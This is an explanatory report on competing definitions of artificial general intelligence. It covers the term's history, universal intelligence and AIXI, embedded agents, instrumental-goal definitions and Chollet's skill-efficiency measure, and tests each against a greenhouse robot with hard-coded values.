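# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether an agent with built-in values qualifies

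## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for an artificial system whose intelligence extends beyond one kind of task. Researchers contrast it with a narrow system, such as a chess program, which is competent in only one domain or a few, however good it is there. A machine that could learn chess, keep a company's accounts and advise on a leaking roof would be a candidate for AGI. Researchers agree on this rough contrast but not on a precise definition. Some define AGI by success at many goals, others by efficient learning or by matching human abilities, and a few by likeness to a living thing that has its own goals and keeps itself going.

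A hypothetical small robot tends seedlings in a greenhouse. It senses light, moisture and obstacles, and moves about on wheels. Its programmer has written three values into its code: keep the battery charged, avoid damage, and keep the seedlings moist. When these conflict, it follows a fixed rule about which comes first. It works without hourly instructions, but it cannot do unrelated tasks, such as sorting the post or answering a question, and it cannot learn to do them. The question is whether this robot is an AGI.

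Anyone who takes "AGI" to mean broad ability will quickly say that the robot doesn't qualify. But someone might hold that intelligence primarily means being an agent with lasting concerns, and that a machine which acts only when a user types a request lacks something the robot has. On that view, the robot is at least the right kind of thing to count as AGI. The two sides could agree about everything the robot does and still disagree about what "AGI" means.

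The same thing happens with far more capable systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one strong claim about current language models against five families of definition. The claim held under only one, the family that counts task performance. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight. But a score on tasks and a rate of learning are still different quantities, and more data about one does not determine the other.

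### Where the term came from

Artificial intelligence began in the 1950s with the aim of building thinking machines comparable to people, before the term "artificial general intelligence" was in use. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that the AI researcher Pei Wang still updates, describes how the mainstream of the field turned to problems in single domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original aim had proved so hard.

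The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, that warned of a new arms race. Gubrud used the term for systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise require human intelligence. Such systems need not be conscious or have abilities their application does not require. They mattered because they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, so that a war machine could go into action without delay or resistance. The definition does not require the machine to have its own goals, which would, if anything, make it less suitable for this use.

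Few people noticed the first coinage, and the name spread from a second, independent one. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General" was also useful because it recalled the g factor, which psychologists infer from the fact that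 people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin contrast AGI with "narrow AI", programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. They describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems that can solve varied problems in varied contexts and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. They also require "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Gubrud's definition has no such requirement. The two founding definitions therefore differ on the point at issue with the greenhouse robot, because Gubrud treats an AGI as an instrument and Goertzel and Pennachin expect it to be in charge of itself to some extent. The preface leaves open whether that means managing its own thinking or choosing its own aims.

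A small research community formed around the name. About 40 people attended a workshop in 2006, and regular conferences began in 2008 and a journal in 2009. According to Wang, many in the community regarded AGI as the original AI, renamed to distinguish it from the single-problem work that had come to be called AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue, while Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls it "a pejorative" that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time.

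Companies then took up the term. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, told an audience in San Francisco that he would talk about approaches to building AGI, and visibly hesitated before the word, according to a profile republished by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that this definition does not explicitly stress generality, even though the G was added to the term to do so. By October 2025 the term had commercial consequences. Wired's *The Man Who Invented AGI* reported a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft that hinged on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI.

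### Generality and level of performance

Generality is the breadth of tasks or environments a system can handle, and level of performance is how well it handles a given task. A handyman who can hang a door, mend a tap and patch plaster has more generality than a piano tuner, even if the tuner is the best in the country at tuning pianos. Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates generality with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. People also drive cars and do algebra, although nothing in their evolutionary past resembled either.

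Generality and performance vary independently. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore classifies systems in a grid. Its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones, and its rows rise from "no AI" through five levels of performance. Most of these levels compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of people literate and fluent in English. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is classed as narrow and superhuman. ChatGPT, as it was in September 2023, is classed as general but at the lowest level of AI, about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Language models have improved greatly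 since, so that placement is out of date, but one example of each kind is enough to show that the two properties are independent.

There is a wrinkle here which is easy to miss. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". Performance is therefore part of the measure of breadth. Take ten tasks, let *pᵢ* be a system's percentile score on task *i*, and count its generality at a threshold *θ* as

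*G(θ)* = the number of tasks on which *pᵢ* ≥ *θ*.

Suppose a specialist scores 100 on one task and 0 on nine others, while an all-rounder scores 60 on all ten. If generality is the number of tasks on which a system passes a threshold, then with a threshold of 50 the specialist's generality is 1 and the all-rounder's is 10. With a threshold of 90, the specialist's is still 1, but the all-rounder's falls to 0. A claim that a machine is "general" is therefore incomplete without a stated threshold, and many disputes about AGI are probably about where to set it.

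The grid also has only two columns, and generality is surely a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to the binary and offer a scale instead. Its levels above zero are, in order, mastery of a single speciality, a family of related tasks, several different domains, the majority of human cognitive domains, and all of them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues grade systems by the minimum performance they reach across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them by the number and diversity of tasks mastered. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the Go program AlphaGo gets a 1, a Waymo driverless car a 2 and ChatGPT-3.5 a 3. The greenhouse robot would get a 1 or, generously, a 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, and there Waymo gets a 4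 and ChatGPT-3.5 only a 2. So the robot's ability to run itself all day is real, but it is no evidence of generality.

Nobody in the field requires an AGI to be completely general. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be, and in their introduction to *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Wang and Goertzel require only a capacity that applies to various environments, not necessarily all, with solutions that need not be optimal. Wang's survey finds three serious readings of "general": a system that can solve every problem people can solve, one that can solve every computable problem, and one that can at least try any problem it can represent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, because cognitive abilities trade off against one another; young children learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. This is a good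 argument against a single all-purpose faculty, but not against breadth as a matter of degree, since a mind with many trade-offs can still handle a far wider range of problems than a greenhouse robot.

The robot fails on all three of Wang's readings, and a definition that gives breadth a smaller role does little to help it. *AGI as Second Being* (2025), which is about as critical of breadth as the literature gets, holds that breadth is "not the foundation of intelligence but its extension". Without what the paper calls generativity, coordination and sustaining, wide coverage is only "a shadow intelligence". This counts against language models, but the robot still doesn't qualify, because the paper reserves the word "general" for breadth that has grown out of those deeper conditions, and the robot has no breadth.

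### Agents, values and goals

An agent, such as a cat stalking a bird, senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven differing definitions from computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook requires little more than sensing and acting, so even a thermostat arguably qualifies. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser in 1997 required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". The greenhouse robot clearly meets the textbook's definition, but it is less clear whether three lines of code written by someone else give it an agenda of its own.

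Built-in values are goals or preferences that a designer or evolution has fixed and that the agent did not choose. For example, evolution gave newborns a liking for sweet tastes. Values are "hard-coded" when a programmer writes them directly into a program.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it serves another goal. For a student who takes a dull summer job to pay for a trip, earning the wages is an instrumental goal, and the final goal is the trip, or perhaps the pleasure of it. If a grandparent offers to pay, the student no longer has a reason to take the job but still wants the trip. A machine with fixed final goals can likewise be very flexible about its instrumental ones. A driverless car with a set destination, for example, still adopts and drops lesser goals at every junction.

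### Two senses of "value-laden"

In this report, a value-laden agent is a machine or animal whose built-in values steer its behaviour, whether or not it has broad ability.

Critics of AGI research argue that definitions of intelligence also contain values. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves approval. OpenAI's definition counts only economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their requirements, and so rank mental work above manual work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not regard such choices as mistakes, but they object that authors present them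 as technical matters when they are open to legitimate political and ethical disagreement.

Both senses can apply to one case without bearing on each other. OpenAI's definition reflects a judgement about what is worth doing, and a machine with no preferences whatever could still satisfy it. That people's values shape the definition of AGI is therefore no reason to think that an AGI must have values. (Writers on alignment have a third use. For the Alignment Forum's *value laden* entry, a category is value-laden if nobody could apply it without knowing a lot about human goals, as with "important side effect".)

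### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The robot raises the question of whether an agent with built-in values is a general intelligence if it is competent only in its niche. A separate question is whether an agent with broad ability counts as one if its values are fixed. For example, a system might be able to write software, negotiate contracts and learn chemistry, but do all of it to keep some seedlings moist, a goal it did not choose and cannot revise.

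People confuse these because they can deny that the robot is an AGI for two different reasons. One is that the robot can do nothing outside the greenhouse, which doesn't apply to the seedling-loving polymath. The other is that the robot merely carries out values somebody else put there. If this is a good reason, it also disqualifies the polymath, however much it can do, and it may disqualify people, who did not choose to like sugar or fear heights. So agreeing that the robot is not an AGI settles very little until the reason is stated. Requiring that an agent be able to change its goals may also be a requirement for autonomy rather than for general intelligence. According to a published commentary, the article *Fully Autonomous AI* reserves full autonomy for agents that can change their goals. One could accept this and still hold that the polymath is a general intelligence that falls short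 of full autonomy.

Seven cases recur in arguments over both questions:

- A thermostat senses temperature and switches a heater, and is about the least that anyone has proposed as an agent.
- A bacterium swims towards food and maintains its own body, without a brain.
- A digger wasp provisions its nest by an elaborate inherited routine.
- AlphaZero is superhuman at three board games and can do nothing else.
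- A dog learns and has wants of its own, over a range well short of a person's.
- A language model handles an enormous range of tasks, mostly when somebody asks.
- A person is the standard example of general intelligence, and starts life with values that evolution supplied.

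## Intelligence as success at many goals in many environments

A well-known attempt to turn breadth into a number came from two researchers already close to this story. Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter had worked out a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and looked for what these had in common. They concluded that to be intelligent is to have a high degree of one thing, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (They wrote "goals", not "its goals", as some later writers misquote them.)

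Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without a body, so theirs considers only what an agent achieves. It leaves out consciousness, understanding and creativity, except where these make a measurable difference to performance.

### The formula and its parts

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are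 strongly biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

The agent, written *π*, is any rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment, written *μ*, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result.

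Reward is used to tell the agent what its goal is. Legg and Hutter decided against building the goal into the agent because each agent would then have only one. Explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understand language, and it doesn't work well even for dogs. So they used rewards, as animal trainers do. A dog's goal is in one sense fixed, since it wants treats, but the trainer can give treats for almost any behavior. Likewise, the formal agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, and whoever designs the environment decides what earns it.

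*V(π, μ)* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*. Adding up rewards over an endless future requires deciding how much later rewards count. One common method multiplies each reward by a constant factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, however, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 steps ahead, which is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1.

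*K(μ)* is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up over all of them:

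*Υ(π)* = Σ 2^(−*K(μ)*) · *V(π, μ)*

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and nobody can give them all the same positive weight and still get a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that guess in this way will on average do better. (The weight depends on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is. An enormously complicated world that paid full reward whatever the agent did would be easy.)

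Summing over many environments also reduces the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" for each one. Anyone who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, a sensible player says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. That player would score higher in this one game, but the sensible player will score higher over a wide range of games.

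### A worked example

Suppose only four environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 4 bits and weights of 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. (Real environments would need far longer programs.) The table gives the expected reward of four invented agents in each environment, and each agent's overall score.

| Agent | A (0.25) | B (0.125) | C (0.0625) | D (0.0625) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
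| Specialist in D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Good generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weak generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The first two rows fit the view that intelligence involves breadth. The specialist in D is perfect at one thing but scores about a fifth as much as the good generalist. However, the specialist in A, which is just as narrow, beats the weak generalist, which has some success in all four environments. The weights add up to 0.5, so an agent that performs at the same level *p* everywhere scores 0.5 × *p*, and the specialist in A beats it whenever *p* is below 0.5.

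The formula weights environments instead of counting them. With a threshold of 0.3, the earlier count of tasks passed would give the weak generalist 4 and the specialist in A only 1. Universal intelligence needs no threshold, which is an advantage, but it lets strong performance in some environments offset weak performance in others, by an amount that depends on their weights. "A wide range" therefore means a large share of the total weight, and one very simple environment can make up a large share.

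A defender can reply that no interesting specialist resembles the specialist in A. The rules of chess take a long program to write down, so chess has a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter therefore give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score, below an almost trivial learner that keeps a table of which action earned the most reward after each observation, picks the best one nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue would easily beat this learner at chess, but only the learner can discover that one of two buttons gives a reward. By the same reasoning, a trained AlphaZero player ranks near the bottom. The greenhouse robot does no better, since a greenhouse is complicated and the robot cannot learn from a reward anywhere else.

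The definition also ranks simple learners sensibly. An agent that remembers two steps scores higher than one that remembers only the last, and an agent that looks two rewards ahead scores higher again, because it will climb a playground slide for the ride down. Legg and Hutter suspect that a human might not score very high next to some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human sensory input, but they leave the question open for lack of experiments. It is still odd for a definition of general intelligence to leave uncertain where humans, the standard example, would rank.

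Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that the definition is less clear where there is no well-defined environment, goal or reward, and gives image generators as an example. One can always make up an environment in which a judge rewards good pictures, but the score then depends heavily on the judge. Language models raise the same difficulty, though one that works through a long task with tools and feedback fits the definition much better.

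### AIXI, and why nobody can compute the score

The agent that does best on this measure is AIXI, which Hutter had already described. At each step, AIXI starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*) for every computable environment and adjusts it by how well that environment fits the history so far. It then works out the results of each possible course of action in each environment and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It has no specialised knowledge of chess or language, but it would learn about whatever environment it was in by dropping the hypotheses that failed.

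AIXI is a mathematical object that nobody can build. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. *K* is therefore not computable, and neither is AIXI, which depends on *K*. Even if all the complexities were known, predicting every future in every environment would be infeasible. The intelligence score also contains *K*, so no procedure can calculate it exactly for an arbitrary agent.

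Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition from a test, and they use randomness as a comparison. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This seems a good reply to the charge that the definition is useless because it is impractical, but it means that disputes about any complicated system have to rest on estimates.

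One could make such an estimate by generating environments at random, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by a substitute for *K* that is computable because it takes a program's running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo had earlier used a substitute of this kind in his C-Test, in which the test-taker gives the next letter in series such as "a, d, g, j", each graded by its complexity. People's results were sensible, but Legg and Hutter object that the test is passive, since nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) then developed the idea of an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system, present or future. According to *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the anYnt project's page, such a test should quickly settle near the subject's level and give a better assessment the longer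 it runs. The hope was to measure apes, people and machines on the same scale.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they do not care, provided the machine succeeds across a huge range of problems. Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that a long enough table of AIXI's first moves scores as close to AIXI as one likes. Anyone who thinks intelligence lies in how efficiently an agent learns will find this unacceptable.

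### Who sets the weights

The worked example depended on its weights, and the argument for those weights has a gap. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. The idea that a sensible agent tries simple hypotheses first is about how to reason under ignorance, and it doesn't imply that doing well in a simple world is better evidence of intelligence than doing well in a complicated one.

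A more technical problem is the choice of reference machine. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and a general-purpose computer could have almost anything among its basic instructions. Suppose environment D takes 2 bits to describe on some machine and A takes 4. The specialist in D then scores 0.25 instead of 0.0625 and overtakes the weak generalist, which stays at 0.20, even though neither agent has changed.

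Legg and Hutter knew that their measure depends on the choice of machine. They argued that changing the machine alters the complexity of anything by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. They expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for capable agents. In pure prediction, the constant does limit the damage, because changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence runs. An agent that acts is more vulnerable, because one bad move can permanently deprive it of later opportunities.

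Leike and Hutter (who was criticising his own theory) proved that for any computable policy, however foolish, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it unless the expected future reward from doing so is close to zero. On this machine, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. AIXI therefore starts out assigning a probability near one to losing all future reward if it departs. Following the policy never produces evidence against this, because the environment behaves normally until the agent departs from it.

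Three results follow for the intelligence score. An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary machine. A properly built AIXI can score close to 0 on a rigged measure on which other agents score close to 1. This happens if the measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment that rewards only agents whose first move differs from AIXI's. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum for some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

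That last phrase goes a little further than the theorems. They show that no guarantee covers all machines, and the machines in the proofs are contrived, as Leike and Hutter say. Nobody has shown that two ordinary programming languages would rank a dog and a thermostat differently. A defender needs a principled way to exclude the contrived machines, and attempts to find one have so far failed. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by calculating which ones other machines can most easily imitate, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard one can imitate each other with short programs, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement is also weak, because a machine rigged so that AIXI obeys whenever its prospects are above one in a thousand can imitate the ordinary machine with only ten extra bits.

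Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI as a whole. Majumdar argues that any claim that a system is an AGI must specify a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Without a distribution of tasks, the claim is "not false but undefined". With all four specified, Majumdar lists nine requirements for AGI. The first is breadth, which means that the agent must reach a set level of performance on a randomly drawn task with at least a set probability. The others include learning within a task, carrying over experience to new tasks and withstanding small disturbances.

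The central proof concerns an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent can qualify if the distribution consists entirely of the first task, but not if it consists entirely of the second. This is correct, but it proves less than the conclusion suggests, because nobody would accept either distribution as a test of generality. A given system might still get the same result under every reasonable distribution.

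A second theorem is supposed to show that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy AGI status, but its proof requires the change to be larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If an AGI may fail on 5% of tasks, an agent that never fails under the original distribution will still pass after any change of up to 5%. A very small change can disqualify only an agent that is already close to the limit.

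Majumdar also argues from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can certify every AGI correctly. Under this theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. The agents in question have limited time and memory, so the theorem probably does not apply to them without further argument.

Universal intelligence meets Majumdar's main demand by specifying its distribution, 2^(−*K*). Legg and Hutter used this to answer critics who cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Universal intelligence weights problems unequally, so the theorem doesn't apply. Majumdar's point is that a claim of generality needs a distribution, and Leike and Hutter's is that mathematics alone doesn't supply a unique one. So people will have to choose one for other reasons, such as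 which tasks matter to them, and can then argue about those reasons.

### An agent inside its environment

In the formula, the agent stands outside the world and exchanges messages with it. Nothing in the environment can damage the agent's memory, rewrite its program or switch it off, and the agent's thinking takes no time. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), compare this with dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things. They point out that a real agent built to maximise the measure would compute forever and never act. An agent that did not recognise that its hardware could be altered might also take terrible risks.

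They fix this in two stages. First they move the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can then read and change them. Next they let the environment run the agent's computations too, so the agent can think only as fast as the surrounding physics allows. There is then no separate agent to score at every step, so a utility function instead scores how things go after the makers place an initial program, up to some maximum length, in the world. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected score.

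Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square patch of cells, and one pattern within it is its "heart". The utility is 1 for every step the heart survives and 0 once it is destroyed. Small moving patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can break up the heart, so a good agent has to avoid or deflect them. Given enough room, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings to do so.

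Legg and Hutter had already refused to include resource limits in their definition. They argued that if such limits are unavoidable, mentioning them is superfluous, and that if somebody discovered vastly more powerful computers, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. These arguments answer the demand that a definition include efficiency, but they don't really address Orseau and Ring's point that a real agent can break. Orseau and Ring's own equation has a different weakness because it needs a description of the universe the agent will live in, which they admit we greatly lack.

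Embedding does little to settle whose goals count. The utility function belongs to the person doing the scoring, even though a patch of cells that preserves its heart sounds like an agent with a value of its own. Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not represent the function internally. A pattern that survived because it was very sturdy would score as well as one that in some sense wanted to survive.

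### Capable agents with other values

Both measures score an agent by a standard set from outside. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues that this is a mistake. She accepts that agents should be tested over many environments, since otherwise a good strategy that failed through bad luck would count as stupid. But she objects that universal intelligence scores every agent on a single fixed goal, reward, so an agent that is very good at achieving something else will get a low score.

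Her example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is extremely good at it. It would be absurd to call this machine stupid because it makes so few staples. Scoring it by a reward that it doesn't pursue is the same mistake in a less obvious form. Such a mismatch could well arise in practice. AI safety researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the match between the objective that training rewards and the one that the trained system pursues. A system may still be highly competent when the two differ.

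The polymath from the previous section, which uses its very broad abilities only to keep seedlings moist, illustrates this effect in the worked example. It could master all four environments if it cared to. Suppose that tending the seedlings happens to earn full reward in B and none in the other three. The polymath then scores 0.125, below the weak generalist's 0.20, even though the weak generalist is less able in all four environments.

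An even more extreme case is an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter observe that this is exactly as hard as getting as much as possible, because reversing the rewards turns one task into the other. The perfect reward-avoider has all of AIXI's abilities but the lowest score of any agent. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) accepts this consequence and extends the framework to include punishments, so that an agent that seeks them out has negative intelligence. It also considers ignoring the minus sign, which would give the reward-avoider full credit. That wouldn't help the polymath, because an agent that ignores reward altogether scores exactly 0 with suitably symmetric reference machines.

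Legg and Hutter partly answer this. They grant that an agent might be intelligent without having any objective, but hold that its intelligence would then be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This doesn't fit the polymath or the paperclip machine, which have objectives and visibly achieve them. Legg and Hutter also concede that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets what happens and assigns reward. They fold the goal system into the environment for convenience. They have a good reason to keep it out of the agent's control, since an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

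Scoring each agent by its own fixed goals would give the paperclip machine credit for paperclips and the polymath credit for seedlings. But agents whose goals are easy to meet would also score well. A machine whose only goal was to stay where it was would get nearly full marks in most environments by doing nothing. An outside standard avoids this problem, but it ignores an agent's skill at pursuing other goals.

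To avoid both problems, Taylor proposes, as a rough definition, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any final goal. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips and one whose final goal is to make staples would do much the same things for a long time, because both need energy, for instance. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro called such aims "basic AI drives". The words "tends to" keep what was right in Legg and Hutter's approach, since they mean success over a range of situations rather than in one lucky or unlucky case.

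This also changes the order in which one describes an agent. Legg and Hutter begin with the goal and measure how well the agent achieves it. Taylor would measure intelligence first, then look at how equally intelligent agents still differ in behaviour. If one group makes paperclips and another makes staples, "final goal" is a reasonable name for the difference. With a mouse, the difference might not look much like a goal.

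She doesn't claim that this makes intelligence and values fully independent. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would achieve few instrumental goals, and a very impatient one would neglect to build up resources. A built-in routine can also make an agent less intelligent by this definition. An otherwise capable machine designed to dig a ditch and fill it in again whenever certain conditions hold wastes effort that it could have put to use.

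There are at least two reasons to doubt that intelligence is the ability to acquire resources. First, gathering energy and influence makes sense for an agent that will act repeatedly, but somebody who solves a single hard mathematics problem shows intelligence without acquiring anything. Acquiring resources may therefore be a typical result of intelligence rather than what intelligence is. Taylor replies that repeated action is the more important case for agents, which is plausible but limits what the definition covers. Second, an agent with a modest goal may score poorly because it needs few resources. If the polymath has one tray of seedlings and all the water it needs, it has little reason to gather more of anything. One could reply that the test should be what the machine would achieve if somebody replaced its goal with another. This seems closer to what people mean by ability, but it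 works only if the goal can be cleanly separated from the rest of the machine, and in a mouse or a person that may not be possible.

Two of the greenhouse robot's three hard-coded values, keeping its battery charged and avoiding damage, are the sort of thing Taylor's definition counts, so the robot would get some credit within the greenhouse. But it couldn't find its charger or its way around in a street or an office, and "tends to" requires success there too.

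## Intelligence as efficient learning and adaptation

A long enough lookup table of AIXI's first moves scores almost as well as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure, although the table has learned nothing. Some researchers consider this reason enough to look for another definition. They hold that intelligence is whatever produces a skill, and that a system's skill alone may only be evidence of someone else's intelligence.

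Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, connects this view with the AI effect, in which a problem seems to require intelligence until a machine solves it, and then people doubt that the machine was intelligent. Xu thinks this doubt is often reasonable, because the developers solved the problem and the machine only carried out their solution. Suppose one chess program follows rules that a grandmaster wrote, while another has worked out the same rules from its own games. Only the second has learned to play, even though both make the same moves.

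### Chollet: skill relative to preparation

The AI researcher François Chollet turned this idea into a measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. Efficiency here takes account of what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the solution goes beyond what the practice showed (the difficulty of generalisation). In simplified form:

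intelligence = the average over all tasks in the range of *w* · *D* / (*P* + *E*)

The value of reaching a fixed standard on a task is *w*, which becomes 0 if the system never reaches it. *D* is the share of the solution that practice leaves the system to find for itself. *P* is the share that the system already contained before it began, and *E* is the information about the solution that practice supplied, in the same units. Information the system already has adds nothing to *E*, but a lesson it failed to absorb counts again when it comes round a second time. (Chollet's full formula also sums over different possible courses of practice.)

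Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins nine games in ten against the same opponent. For both, *w* is 1, *D* is 0.6 and *P* is 0.2. One needs 20 hands, which gives it an *E* of 0.1, and the other needs 20,000 hands, which gives it an *E* of 1.0. They end up equally skilled, but the quick learner scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0 and the slow learner scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

Another player follows a strategy that its programmer wrote entirely in advance, so its *P* is 1 and its *E* is 0. For the last column of the table, we assume a range of ten different games. The learners do equally well at all ten, and the scripted player fails at every game except the one its strategy was written for.

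| Player | *P* | *E* | Score on the card game | Average over ten games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scripted player | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

On its own game, the scripted player slightly beats the slow learner. This is awkward for a definition that is supposed to give no credit for skills someone else built in, though the formula actually only reduces the credit for them. The script's limits become clear when the range of tasks includes games its programmer did not foresee, so the choice of tasks matters as much here as it did for universal intelligence.

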